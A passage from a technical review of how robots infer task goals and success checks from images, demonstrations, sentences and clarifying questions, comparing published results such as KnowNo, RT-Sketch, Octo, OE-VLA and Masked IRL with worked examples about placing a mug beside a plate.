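Here *f*(*o*; θ) is the predicted probability that image *o* shows a success, *L* is the penalty for a wrong prediction, ∇ gives the direction in which the total penalty rises fastest, and α is the step size.
3. Test the adjusted classifier on other images from the same task, including failures.
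4. Change the starting parameters θ so that the same adjustment would have led to fewer errors, and repeat with other tasks.
5. For a new task, make the adjustment with the user's five images.

An ordinary classifier that saw only successes could learn to accept everything, but such a classifier would fail step 3 of this method. The training also teaches the classifier which differences seldom matter. The researchers put the robot's arm in random positions in the training images and added unrelated objects to about a third of them, so that neither the arm's position nor the added objects could help the classifier tell a success from a failure.

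The classifier's probabilities aren't always reliable, so Xie and colleagues rewarded the robot only when the probability was above a threshold, which they chose using a separate set of tasks. The reward was then the probability itself. This reduces false acceptances, but the robot also gets no reward for some good states to which the classifier assigns a low probability.

They compared the classifier with two measures of distance to the nearest of the five images. One measured distance between pixels, and the other measured distance between the embeddings of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images.

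| Test | Pixel distance | Embedding distance | Classifier | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping a simulated rope: median error | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Walking to an object in a 3D game: successes | 33.0% | 44.0% | 77.8% | not tested |

In 20 tasks, the real arm had to arrange pairs of objects that were absent from the training images. It succeeded substantially more often with the classifier than with either distance measure, and the most common failures involved unfamiliar objects nearby. About half the failures on single arrangements came from the planner or its predictions rather than the classifier. In the rope test, when the robot did badly, it was usually because it found shapes that the classifier wrongly accepted.

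Three of the four researchers worked on that last problem in a study published the following year. It has also become common to train judges such as RoboReward and RoboJev on successes and failures from many tasks, but these judges receive an instruction instead of example images. A user can name any task, but she can't show such a judge what distance from the plate she considers too far.

### Questions about finished scenes

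In the later study, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), a robot asks the user about its results while it learns. The user first provides 80 images of success, and the robot practises with a classifier's output as its reward. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user the image that the classifier has rated most highly since the last question and asks whether it shows the completed task.

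Singh and colleagues found that the more obvious choice, asking about the image on which the classifier is least certain, didn't work very well. A robot in training looks for states with a high reward, so the classifier's most damaging errors are false acceptances, which are all among the images it rates highly.

They combined the questions with VICE, which labels every state the robot visits as a failure when it trains the classifier. Some of those states are actually successes, and each yes from the user adds one of them to the positive examples. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded on a real robot arm after training.

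| Task | Questions asked | VICE with questions | Questions only | VICE only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 75 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The user answered questions about fewer than one state in 200. The bookshelf had several empty slots, and the initial images showed books in different slots, so the classifier could learn to accept more than one final state. The robot usually put the book in the nearest slot. With a single goal image, it would have had to carry the book to the slot in the picture.

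The success rates show that the robot reached acceptable states, but they don't measure how many acceptable states the classifier would have rejected. The questions do little to find those states. If the handle pointed towards the person in all 80 images, the classifier might give a low rating to a mug with its handle turned away, and the robot would then be unlikely to produce that state or ask about it.

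### Questions about neglected features

A person may also let a feature that matters to her vary because she is paying attention to something else. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone showing a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her distance from the laptop varies. A robot that took variation as a sign of indifference would conclude that the distance doesn't matter to her.

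In their model, a person produces a path τ with probability

*P*(τ) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) ),

where φᵢ is the value of feature *i* added up along the path, θᵢ is how much the feature matters to her and βᵢ is how consistently she attends to it. Only the product of β and θ affects her behaviour. A product near zero can therefore mean that she doesn't care about the feature or that she wasn't paying attention to it.

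The robot calculates each feature's variance across the demonstrations and compares it with the variances of simulated demonstrators, some of whom pursue the feature while others ignore it. It needs this comparison because 10 cm may be a large variation in one feature and a small one in another. For each possible set of neglected features, the robot calculates the probability of the observed variances, and it chooses the most probable set. It then uses a template to tell the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take this feature into account. When it learns the reward, it gives the new demonstrations more weight for the features it named and the old ones more weight for the rest.

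Merker and colleagues first tested this with simulated people whose ten initial demonstrations ignored one of four features. With up to five further demonstrations, the robot recovered their true preferences faster than one that asked about randomly chosen features. The exception was the cup's height above the table. Simulated people who attended to the other three features also happened to keep the cup low, so the reward was already high at the start. The method also helped when the demonstrations ignored two features, but how much it helped depended on which two.

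Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed the path it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers used the learned reward to select paths and scored them by the true objectives, normalised by the range of true rewards. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no explanation and by 0.016 when it showed its path.

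Most of that difference comes from the weighting. Without it, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature, and with the same weighting in every condition the differences were no longer statistically significant. The comparison is still reasonable in one respect, because a robot that hasn't named a feature has no good reason to assume that people attended to it. The participants' reports also support asking the question. When the robot named the feature, they overwhelmingly said they had emphasised it, but after watching the robot's path they often picked the wrong feature. However, five participants preferred the question, five preferred seeing the path and two preferred no guidance.

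The researchers told all participants beforehand that the four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. The study therefore tested whether people respond usefully when the robot asks about the right feature, but not whether the question can reveal if someone overlooked a feature or doesn't care about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does. That first question might be enough for the direction of a mug's handle.

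### Questions about an instruction

A robot can also ask before it acts. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early system of this kind. KnowNo uses a language model to propose four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability. Language models are often overconfident, so KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples with known answers.

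Suppose the robot should be right at least 85% of the time and the designer has 400 such examples. The designer scores each example as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the 341st, since 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If only one option is left, the robot acts on it, and otherwise it asks a question.

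For "put the mug next to the plate", the model might give 0.45 to the right side, 0.30 to the left, 0.15 to the front, 0.07 to the back and 0.03 to the unlisted option. The robot would then ask whether the person meant right or left. If she wanted the mug in front, both options would be wrong, and the method allows such errors in up to 15% of cases. Allowing fewer errors would lower the threshold and add more options to the question.

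The method guarantees that the robot completes at least the chosen share of tasks. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that this holds for 99% of the calibration sets a designer might collect. The guarantee also requires that new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, that the text given to the model fully describes the objects, that the person answers truthfully, and that the robot can carry out whatever the person chooses.

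| Task | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | in 92% of trials |
| Sorting toy food, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | in 67% of trials |
| Office kitchen, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | never |

In the kitchen, the robot's plans met the target, but its completed tasks fell short because it failed to carry out some correct plans. These tests contained many deliberately ambiguous situations, which helps explain why the robot asked so often.

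The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. A robot could meet an 85% target by satisfying everyone who wants the mug on the right, while always failing the neighbour who wants it somewhere else.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a current successor that starts from movements the robot's policy can produce. The policy proposes several movements, a learned model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes these results in words and compares them with the instruction. Conformal prediction again decides which options remain, including "none of the above". If one suitable movement remains, the robot carries it out, and if several options remain, it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot requests a person's help with the movement and learns from the correction. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in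 ambiguous situations over earlier methods that choose among movements without this calibration.

Turning the results into words limits what the robot can ask about. If one movement would leave the mug 17 cm from the plate and another 24 cm, but the model describes both as "the mug is to the right of the plate", the robot can't ask about the distance.

Other researchers are working on the questions themselves. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes the answers it receives are correct and does not try to make its questions easy to answer. In *CLARA* (2026), clarifying questions brought a model's results closer to what users meant by vague commands. Those results were visual, and the researchers left real-world robots to future research.

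Even a good multiple-choice question settles only part of the final state. If the robot asks whether "next to the plate" means left, right, front or back, the person's answer leaves a quarter of the ring of accepted positions. She would still reject 277 of the remaining 337 cm², mostly because the mug would be too far away or too far forward or back.

### When variation misleads

Suppose the person turns the handle towards herself nine times out of ten, out of habit. The chance that it points towards her in all five of a robot's recordings is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The robot would need 22 recordings for a 90% chance of seeing at least one exception. Coincidences also become more likely as the number of features grows. With ten features that each take one of two values at random, there is a 48% chance that at least one of them stays the same in all five recordings.

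The example-based methods above do little to correct such a habit. A narrow Gaussian marks the handle's direction as important. The system by Merker and colleagues asks about features that vary, so a constant feature looks like one the person attended to. Singh and colleagues' robot asks about the scenes its classifier scores highest, which probably have the handle in the usual place.

When two features are correlated, such as the mug's place beside the plate and its place near the edge, more recordings of the same kind don't help show which one matters. Merker and colleagues assume in their calculations that the variances of different features are independent, but acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice.

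Assumptions from earlier tasks can be wrong for a new one. Xie and colleagues trained their rope classifier on ropes of random colours in random places, because only the shape mattered. Someone who wanted the rope in a particular corner could provide five images with the rope there, but the classifier would already have been trained to ignore position. Similarly, a classifier that has learned to ignore the arm may have trouble detecting that the gripper is still holding the object.

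A language model's general knowledge can have the same effect. To avoid pointless questions, Merker and colleagues had GPT-5.2 remove irrelevant features in some of their simulations. Their prompt defines a feature as relevant only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable result. If in doubt, the model should treat the feature as irrelevant. This works well for a fork lying near the path of a coffee cup, but the model would probably also remove the direction of a mug's handle, and the neighbour who does care about it would never be asked.

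A robot can avoid most of these problems by asking about a scene that differs from the recordings in only one feature. Asking "Would it be all right with the handle turned away?" cuts the eight original checks to four, whatever the answer. Two more such questions, one about the side and one about the edge, leave a single check. With ten features, ten answers are enough to pick one of the 1,024 possible checks, if each feature is either required or free and the person answers correctly.

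The robot doesn't have to ask all of this at once. While the plate is near the front edge, it can put the mug to the right of the plate with the handle towards her, which passes all eight checks. If somebody moves the plate to the middle of the table, the robot has to ask whether she wants the mug beside the plate or near the edge. A check that judges other robots' work can't choose a placement that avoids the question. If another robot leaves the handle pointing at the wall, the check has to pass or fail that result.

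## What happens when the same task is given in different forms?

Several research groups have used sentences, pictures or recordings to give robots the same tasks, and compared the results. If a robot does better with a photograph than with a sentence, the photograph may have conveyed more about the goal, or the robot may have had more practice with photographs. The researchers may also have scored the robot by how closely the scene resembled the photograph, which favours photographs whatever the person wanted. In most of the comparisons below, at least two of these explanations could account for the difference.

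Most of them also measure how policies behave, which is only indirect evidence of which outcomes a success check built from the same sentence or picture would accept.

### Three policies at one countertop

*RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) makes the most closely matched comparison. It uses three policies trained on the same set of roughly 80,000 recordings of people steering a robot by remote control. RT-1, an existing policy, takes a sentence as its goal, RT-Goal-Image takes a picture of the finished scene, and RT-Sketch takes a drawing of it. The last frame of each recording served as its goal image. The researchers sketched 500 of these frames by hand and used them to train a network to convert the rest into drawings. The policies share most of their design, but RT-1 processes its sentence separately, while the other two receive the goal picture together with the latest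 camera images.

The tests covered six skills, with 15 arrangements of objects for each. For every arrangement, the researchers had a photograph of the starting scene, a photograph of the finished scene, a sentence and a set of sketches. An operator rebuilt the starting scene before each attempt, so all three policies started from the same scene.

The main score was the distance in pixels between an object's centre in the scene the robot produced and its centre in the goal photograph. The researchers also counted attempts with excessive retrying, in which the robot kept picking objects up and putting them down again to improve the match, sometimes undoing its progress or knocking objects off the table.

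| Skill | Error, words | Error, sketch | Error, goal image | Retrying, words | Retrying, sketch | Retrying, goal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 0% | 6% | 33% |
| Pick an object from a drawer | 5.69 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Open a drawer | 4.51 | 3.34 | 4.98 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Close a drawer | 2.69 | 3.02 | 3.71 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
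| Knock an object over | 7.39 | 5.36 | 5.63 | 0% | 13% | 40% |
| Place an object upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 | 6% | 0% | 27% |

Goal images gave smaller errors than words on four skills and larger errors on the two drawer skills. Most of these differences are a pixel or two, about as much as the errors varied between attempts. People hardly noticed them. Sundaresan and colleagues showed videos of the attempts to 62 people who did not know the system, and on nearly all skills these viewers agreed or strongly agreed that RT-Sketch had met the goal. They rated the other two policies similarly.

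The difference in retrying is harder to dismiss. The robot retried in about 20 of the 90 attempts with goal images, five with sketches and one with words. Sundaresan and colleagues think that RT-Goal-Image put too much weight on matching the picture's pixel-level details exactly. These policies end an attempt by outputting a stop signal, so continuing to adjust a scene that is already good is similar to a false rejection. This is the best evidence in the comparison for the common complaint that images specify too much.

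The error figures probably make RT-Goal-Image, the policy that retried most, look more accurate than it was. To measure the error, a person chose the video frame that best matched the goal, which was not necessarily the last one. A robot that set a can down perfectly and then knocked it off the table could still get a low error. RT-Goal-Image's final states may have been much worse than the ones measured.

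### In the right place but lying down

In the videos, RT-1, which was instructed in words, stood the cans and bottles upright, but not where they stood in the goal photograph. RT-Goal-Image and RT-Sketch tended to put them in the right place and then stop without turning them upright. The table shows almost the opposite ranking for placing an object upright, with goal images best and words worst.

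The distance between centres ignores orientation, so a can lying on its side in the photographed spot scores well. The instruction "place the can upright" doesn't specify a spot, so if the person only wants the can to stand, RT-1's 7.84-pixel distance isn't an error. A success check based on this score would wrongly accept a can on its side and wrongly reject an upright can a little farther along the counter.

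The goal photograph showed the can upright, so the image-guided robot had the information it needed. The movement was learnable too, since RT-1 had learned it from the same recordings. RT-Goal-Image and RT-Sketch could also knock cans over when the picture showed one lying down. Sundaresan and colleagues don't establish why uprighting was different. A likely reason is that the sentence names the one feature that matters, while in the picture the can's orientation is one detail among many, and moving the can to the right place already removes much of the visible difference between the scene and the goal.

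Viewers rated the attempts at this skill by answering two questions. One was whether the robot had done what the sentence described. The other was whether the objects in the video were where the picture or sketch showed them. RT-Sketch essentially failed on the first question but did better on the second, so a success check based on the sentence disagreed with one based on the picture or sketch about the same attempts. Of the comparisons here, this one comes closest to measuring which end states count as success under each form.

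### Clutter and unclear sentences

The researchers then repeated 15 of the trials in which the robot had to move one object near another, with five to nine extra objects on the countertop. With goal images the error rose from 3.89 to 7.95 pixels, and excessive retrying doubled to 67% of attempts. The robot often picked up a wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. With sketches the error rose only to 4.78 pixels and retrying to 13%. The researchers did not run these trials with words.

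RT-Sketch presumably did better than RT-Goal-Image in cluttered scenes partly because a sketch, unlike a photograph, can leave out whatever doesn't matter. In one trial, the sketch showed a fruit near some others, and any of several fruits on the counter would have matched it. But RT-Sketch had also trained on more varied goals, including line drawings, coloured drawings, pictures reduced to their edges and the original photographs. A policy that has seen the same goal drawn in several ways may learn to ignore incidental detail in any picture. Giving RT-Sketch plain photographs as goals in the cluttered scenes would help distinguish between these explanations.

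A sketch's precision also depends on how accurately the person draws it. The results above used sketches traced over a camera picture. In five trials with freehand sketches, the error on the same skill was 7.21 pixels, about twice the 3.49 for tracings and worse than the 5.43 for words. Five trials are few, but they suggest that much of the tracings' precision came from the photograph underneath.

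Another 15 trials used ambiguous or unusual sentences and did not include goal images. RT-1's average error was 8.03 pixels, compared with 4.45 for RT-Sketch. RT-1 retried excessively in 40% of attempts, compared with 13% for RT-Sketch. The viewers rated RT-Sketch more than twice as high as RT-1.

Only some of these sentences were ambiguous, such as "Move apple near orange" when there are several oranges. "Move left apple near orange" specifies which apple to move, but RT-1's training hadn't included phrases like "left apple". "Complete the rainbow" was even less familiar. The gap of 3.58 pixels therefore reflects RT-1's limited vocabulary as well as the vagueness of language. Xu and Wu's tests of different wordings showed that newer policies such as π0.5 handle such phrases better.

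Even when a sentence was truly ambiguous, RT-1 often failed under any reading of it, because it tended to pick up one of the objects mentioned and then make no further progress. But if the robot had moved the apple to a different orange from the one in the reference photograph, it would have satisfied the sentence and still received a large error.

### How much practice the policy had

Octo, the policy that V-JEPA 2's researchers later retrained, can take either a sentence or a goal image. Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) report in *Octo* that its success rate on a WidowX, a small robot arm, was 25% higher with goal images than with words. They probably mean 25 percentage points rather than a quarter more successes, because elsewhere they describe the difference between 72% and 20% as 52%. The tests with words consisted of ten attempts at putting a carrot on a plate and ten at putting an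 eggplant in a pot. If the goal-image tests were the same size, a gap of 25 points would be five more successes in twenty attempts.

Ghosh and colleagues offer two explanations. They first suggest that goal images give the robot more information about how to do the task. Later they point out that only 56% of the training data came with sentences, while goal images are available for every recording because any later frame can serve as the goal for an earlier one. The second explanation seems stronger for these tasks, because "Put the carrot on the plate" already names the object and the destination, and a robot doesn't need to know the exact spot on the plate to succeed.

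Tests of a smaller Octo model show how much such gaps depend on how a policy is built and trained. The tests compared six versions of the model on two tasks given in words and two given as goal images, with ten attempts at each task. The table shows the average result for each pair of tasks.

| Version of the small model | Two tasks in words | Two tasks as goal images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85% | 80% |
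| Trained on 11 datasets instead of 25 | 80% | 40% |
| Trained only on data from the test robot | 45% | 40% |
| Different image encoder | 70% | 70% |
| Movements predicted as single best values | 50% | 20% |
| Movements chosen from a fixed list | 10% | 25% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and those given as goal images involved objects missing from that robot's training data. Within each column, though, going from 11 datasets to 25 barely changed the success rate on tasks given in words but doubled it on tasks given as goal images. Someone testing only the 11-dataset version might have concluded that words work twice as well as goal images.

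*Unveiling the Potential of Vision-Language-Action Models with Open-Ended Multimodal Instructions* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more forms in a single policy. Its VLA, OE-VLA, accepts typed sentences, pictures of written sentences, sentences with small pictures in place of object names, goal images, and demonstrations reduced to about four frames. Each form made up roughly a fifth of the training data. The tests used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm attempts five tasks in a row. The score is the average number it completes before its first failure.

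They also made an easy and a hard test set for every form except typed sentences. In the easy set, goal images and demonstrations come from the robot's own surroundings and camera position. In the hard set, they come from other environments and viewpoints, the object pictures come from the web, and the text in the pictures is handwritten.

| How the robot receives the task | Small model, easy | Large model, easy | Small model, hard | Large model, hard |
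|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed sentence | 2.70 | 2.99 | – | – |
| Typed sentence, after training on nothing else | 3.18 | 3.49 | – | – |
| Sentence shown in a picture | 2.74 | 3.58 | 1.74 | 3.14 |
| Sentence with pictures of the objects | 3.01 | 3.46 | 2.43 | 3.33 |
| Goal image | 2.30 | 3.26 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| Frames from a demonstration | 2.95 | 3.60 | 1.70 | 3.00 |

The typed sentences used CALVIN's ordinary tests, listed here under "easy". The large model completed an average of 3.26 tasks with goal images and 2.99 with typed sentences. When the researchers trained the same model only on typed sentences, its score with them rose to 3.49, higher than the goal-image score. The sentences conveyed the same information as before, so the extra half a task came from training.

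A sentence shown in a picture also conveys the same content as a typed one, yet the large model scored 3.58 with pictured sentences and 2.99 with typed ones. Different test sequences may explain part of this gap. Zhao and colleagues point to the training mix, in which forms involving pictures outnumbered typed sentences by nearly four to one. Since scores differed by 0.59 between two forms with identical content, it is hard to conclude much from the 0.27 gap between typed sentences and goal images.

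### When a single picture says too little

On the hard tests, the large model's score fell from 3.26 to 1.25 with goal images, but only from 3.60 to 3.00 with demonstrations. Training explains this gap less well, because goal images and demonstrations both consist of ordinary pictures, passed through the same image encoder, and had about the same share of the training data.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difficulty with goal images from other environments to the limited information in a single image. Such an image differs from the robot's current view almost everywhere, so comparing the two doesn't reveal what the person wants changed. A demonstration also shows the scene before the task, so the change is visible even in an unfamiliar room.

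The comparison between model sizes also suggests that the goal images lack necessary information. The large model did much better than the small one with every other form in the hard set, but slightly worse with goal images (1.25 versus 1.29). A better model can't recover information that the image doesn't contain. Training may still have contributed to the weak results with goal images, because the goal images used in training came from 80-frame segments of recordings, while the demonstrations covered whole tasks. An image taken partway through a task doesn't reliably show what the finished task looks like.

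Demonstrations don't always specify a task well. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) trained a real robot on 100 tasks, using 25,877 recordings of robots and 18,726 videos of people. The robot received each task as either a sentence or a video of a person doing it. They then tested it on tasks it hadn't been trained on, with four or five irrelevant objects on the table.

| Tasks | Sentence | Human video |
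|---|---|---|
| 21 tasks from training | 40% | 24% |
| 4 new tasks, with objects from a single training set | 48% | 19% |
| 24 new tasks, mixing objects from two training sets | 29% | 2% |
| All 28 new tasks | 32% | 4% |

The figures for the groups of 4 and 24 tasks are averages of the published success rates for each task. Jang and colleagues conclude that inferring a task from a video is much harder than inferring it from a sentence, particularly if the task is new. This describes their system fairly, but it doesn't show that the videos contained less information.

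Part of the problem lies in how the robot processed the videos. Sentences went through a language encoder already trained on a large amount of text. For videos, the researchers had to train a new encoder. It tended to memorise the scenes, so they also trained it to predict the encoding of the matching sentence. If it did this perfectly, a video would give the policy the same information as the sentence. Any extra detail kept from the video, such as where on the tray the person put the sponge, would count as prediction error. For new tasks, the researchers also averaged the encodings of several videos, which would blur such details further.

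In a control on the training tasks, the robot received only a number identifying the task instead of a sentence. It succeeded in 42% of attempts, compared with 40% when given sentences, so the sentences weren't what limited its performance on these tasks. On new tasks, the most common failures happened in the last centimetre, when the robot didn't close its gripper, didn't let go, or dropped the object just beside its target. A policy can make these mistakes even when the goal is complete and perfectly understood.

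OE-VLA's demonstrations came from simulation, and its model had learned from large collections of images and text before it controlled a robot. The model did at least as well with demonstrations as with typed sentences. The two studies don't show whether videos or words work better in general, but they suggest that a robot needs a good way to interpret a video before it can use the extra information.

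### Finding an object by name, description or picture

*GOAT-Bench* (Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) offers another comparison, in navigation, where the goal is simpler. Simulated robots had to find objects in scanned buildings, and each goal was given as a name such as "couch", a longer description, or a picture of the object. A robot succeeded if it stopped within a metre of the goal object before using up 500 actions. The pictures therefore only had to identify the object, and the robot didn't have to reproduce the scene they showed.

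The best form of goal depended on the method. One method builds a map of the objects it has seen and matches each new goal against them. It is a version of *GOAT* (2023), a system for real robots that uses one program to match words with images and another to match images with images. A second method trains a separate policy for each form. The map-based method succeeded in 29.4% of searches when given names, compared with 25.8% for the separate policies. It was about five percentage points ahead with descriptions but about 15 points behind with pictures.

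A third method used a single policy and encoded all three forms with the same model, CLIP, but the comparison still wasn't fair. The policy succeeded in 25.7% of searches by name and only 16.8% overall, which implies an average of about 12% for descriptions and pictures, assuming equal numbers of all three forms. Descriptions and pictures contain more information about the object than its name does, but Khanna and colleagues believe that CLIP fails to capture the details in them that distinguish one couch from another.

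The researchers also altered the goals without changing what a person would understand by them. They replaced names with synonyms, had a language model paraphrase the descriptions, and added noise to the pictures. On average, the map-based method lost 53% of its successes and the separate policies lost 25%. Synonyms hurt the map-based method most because its object detector didn't recognise the less common words. Someone who says "sofa" instead of "couch" still means the same goal, so these losses come entirely from how the robot interprets it.

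Some of the descriptions were flawed. Programs wrote them from a picture of the object and a list of things nearby. One describes a grey couch "on the left side of the room", but a robot that comes in by another door may find it on the right. A person describing the couch to a guest would probably have noticed the problem, so low scores with such descriptions don't show that words are a poor way to identify furniture.

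Replacing the map-based method's object recognition with correct labels also raised its success rate from 26.3% to 56.7%. This 30-point gain is about twice the gap between the method and the separate policies when goals were given as pictures.

### Scores that favour one form

Every comparison needs a score, and the score has to be based on some description of the goal. Sundaresan and colleagues measured the distance to a photograph. Jang and colleagues named their tasks with sentences such as "place sponge in tray", which count any position in the tray as a success, so a robot that copied the exact position from a video would score no higher. In GOAT-Bench, a robot given only the word "couch" cannot tell which of two couches is the goal. If the one-metre rule then applies to a particular couch, the robot's score depends on information that only a description or picture could have provided.

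The mug example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one robot receives the person's exact 42-word instruction and is equally likely to put the mug anywhere in her 60 cm² rectangle. Another receives her photograph and is equally likely to put it anywhere within 2 cm of the place shown. The table gives each robot's root-mean-square distance from the photographed place, the kind of average Sundaresan and colleagues used.

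| Photograph | Robot | Distance from the photographed place | Results she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in the middle of the rectangle | Given the instruction | 3.4 cm | 100% |
| Mug in the middle of the rectangle | Given the photograph | 1.4 cm | 100% |
| Mug near a corner of the rectangle | Given the instruction | 5.6 cm | 100% |
| Mug near a corner of the rectangle | Given the photograph | 1.4 cm | 63% |

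When the mug is in the middle, she is equally happy with both robots, but the instruction scores more than twice as badly as the photograph. When the mug is near a corner, the instruction scores four times as badly, although she accepts all of its results and rejects more than a third of those from the photograph. If she had wanted the mug exactly where she photographed it, the score would have been right and the instruction would have been too imprecise.

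A yes-or-no score such as CALVIN's or Octo's avoids this bias but can hide real differences. If any carrot on the plate counts as success, a goal image gets no credit for specifying which part of the plate. Language instructions can also do well or badly in a comparison depending on who wrote them, since success rates varied a lot with the wording in Xu and Wu's tests.

Researchers could compare success checks directly, without running the robot. They would collect a fixed set of final scenes, including acceptable ones that look nothing like the photograph and near misses that would satisfy a loosely worded sentence. The person would judge every scene, and the researchers would count how often the verdict of a check built from her sentence, her photograph or her recording differed from hers. Clumsy grippers would no longer affect the result, but the training of a learned judge still could.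 RoboJev, for example, has only received its goals as sentences, so it would need practice with photographs and recordings before the comparison was fair.

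## Can two forms together describe the target better than one?

The person at the table can say "put the mug next to the plate" and also hand over her photograph. How much this helps depends on how the designer of the success check combines the instruction and the photograph.

### Requiring both checks to pass

One way is to build a check from the sentence and another from the photograph, and to accept a final state only if it passes both. If the two checks have accepted sets *A*₁ and *A*₂, the combined check accepts

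*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂.

When a state must pass both checks, a bad state gets through only if both wrongly accept it, so there are never more false acceptances than with either check alone. But every false rejection remains, because either check can reject a good state on its own. Requiring both therefore helps when the two checks are too loose in different ways, but it can't correct a check that is too strict.

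In the mug example, any state within the photograph's limits of 2 cm and 15° also passes the "next to" check. Requiring both checks is therefore the same as using the photograph's check alone, which accepts about 1.7% of the states she wants, so the sentence adds nothing. Accepting states that pass either check is no better, because it allows the whole ring around the plate, just as the "next to" check does.

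The sentence helps more if the photograph's check is loose. With a radius of 7.5 cm, that check falsely accepts 117 cm² outside her rectangle. In about 38 cm² of this area, the mug would rest partly on the plate, which "next to" rules out. The combined check still accepts her whole rectangle but falsely accepts only 79 cm² outside it.

### Words for the features, a photograph for the values

Suppose that she hands over the photograph and says, "Only the mug's place beside the plate matters." The designer can then drop the handle and the napkin from the photograph's check and keep the position. The check now accepts 21% of the intended states instead of 1.7%, still without a false acceptance. (A sketch can do part of this by itself, because she can leave the napkin out of the drawing.)

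The remaining 79% fail because the photograph shows one acceptable position but not how far from it the mug is allowed to be. She can also state that distance in words.

| How the check uses the sentence and the photograph | Accepted area | Intended states accepted | Falsely accepted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only: "next to" | 1,348 cm² | 100% | 1,288 cm² |
| Photograph only | 12.6 cm² | 1.7% | 0 |
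| Both checks must pass | 12.6 cm² | 1.7% | 0 |
| Either check may pass | 1,348 cm² | 100% | 1,288 cm² |
| Words name the relevant feature, photograph gives its value | 12.6 cm² | 21% | 0 |
| The same, and words allow 3 cm to either side and 5 cm forward or back | 60 cm² | 100% | 0 |

The last row depends on a photograph with the mug in the middle of her rectangle. If the photograph shows the mug 19 cm to the right and 4 cm forward, the same words cover only 40% of the states she intends, plus 36 cm² that she would reject. She would have to say separately how far the mug may move in each direction, so she might as well give the whole 42-word instruction. With the photograph, she doesn't have to measure the position, but she still has to think about the tolerances.

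### A before picture, an after picture and a sentence

In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly divided the work between images and text in a success check they used to train robots by trial and error. A vision-language model, GPT-5.5, receives three pictures: the scene at the start, the scene after the task has succeeded, and the scene to judge. The accompanying text describes the objects and the change the robot should make. The researchers also instruct the model to consider only the change in the object's state, ignoring absolute positions and, for most tasks, the robot's arm.

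Some of the prompts also specify how complete a task must be to count as a success. A half-pressed button or a partly open door counts as unfinished. The after picture shows a fully open door, but it doesn't show whether a slightly less open door would also count.

They first tested the model on 20 images of a robot turning the handle of a valve. Ten showed successes. In the other ten, the arm was in nearly the same pose but the robot had not touched the handle. With the before and after pictures, the model judged every image correctly. With only the task description and the image to judge, its accuracy was 42%, which is slightly worse than guessing. (Since 42% of 20 isn't a whole number, this is presumably an average over repeated runs.)

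In a second set of 20 images, the arm's pose differed from the one in the after picture, though the arm never blocked the view. The model accepted 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so its answers no longer indicated whether the valve had turned. The prompts for the valve tasks are among the few that don't tell the model to ignore the arm. The result shows how much a different arm pose can mislead the model, but not whether adding that instruction would have prevented this.

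To address this, Liu and colleagues' program compares every picture from an attempt with pictures of success and sends the model only the closest match. If no picture reaches a similarity of 0.95, the program counts the attempt as a failure without using the model. On three simulated tasks, this method classified attempts more accurately and produced better policies than always sending the last picture.

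This requirement also means an attempt must pass two checks. A robot that turns the valve with its arm in an unusual pose may fail the first, regardless of what the model is instructed to ignore. The check can also accept a valve that the robot closed and then knocked open again, because it uses the most promising moment instead of the final state. These errors may be acceptable during training, but they would be harder to accept when testing finished robots.

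### A sentence that shows what to learn from a recording

Words can narrow down the target of a demonstration in the same way. The three recordings of the mug fitted eight different checks, but "put it to the right of the plate" would single out one.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, had language models do this kind of narrowing. In their experiments a robot arm carries a coffee mug to a given place, past a table, a laptop and a person. Users differ in what they want the mug to stay close to or away from. The robot describes each moment with 19 numbers, which cover the position and rotation of its gripper, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. The method has four steps:

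1. If the instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration curves around the laptop, the model may complete the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". If several completions fit, it returns them all.
2. A second language model reads the completed instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). These marks form the mask *m*.
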